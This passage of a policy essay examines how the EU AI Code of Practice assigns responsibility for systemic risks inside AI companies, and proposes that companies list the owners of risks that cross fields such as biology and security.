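A company that follows this arrangement names a person responsible for each part of the business that could create a risk. This works better for boundary hazards than dividing responsibility by field. If one manager owns the laboratory agent as a product, that manager is responsible for both its weak software and its biological dangers, and cannot pass either to a colleague. The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

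The arrangement works less well for hazards that involve several products, or a product and a research project. The Code allows executives to delegate by research domain, which could recreate the gap between biology and security among the people they delegate to. Companies must judge whether each systemic risk and the "overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and must consider whether one risk could set off others. These duties give companies a reason to look at combinations of fields, but no measure in the chapter requires them to list those combinations, examine them, or name an owner for what they find.

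The Illinois requirement for an annual audit does not by itself create such an owner. The clearinghouse would decide who audits a company, but it would not decide who inside the company must act.

Regulators can have the same gap. In a statement on the Code's publication, the chairs and vice-chairs who led its drafting complained that staff at the EU's AI Office were so busy with urgent deadlines that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked for a technical foresight unit, and for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

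A rule on boundary hazards would need few new procedures. Every company that signs the chapter must already describe how it allocates responsibility for risk and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The office could ask companies to attach a table listing each pair of fields, its owner and the date of its last joint review. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, so the summer of 2027 would be a suitable time to make the table a requirement.
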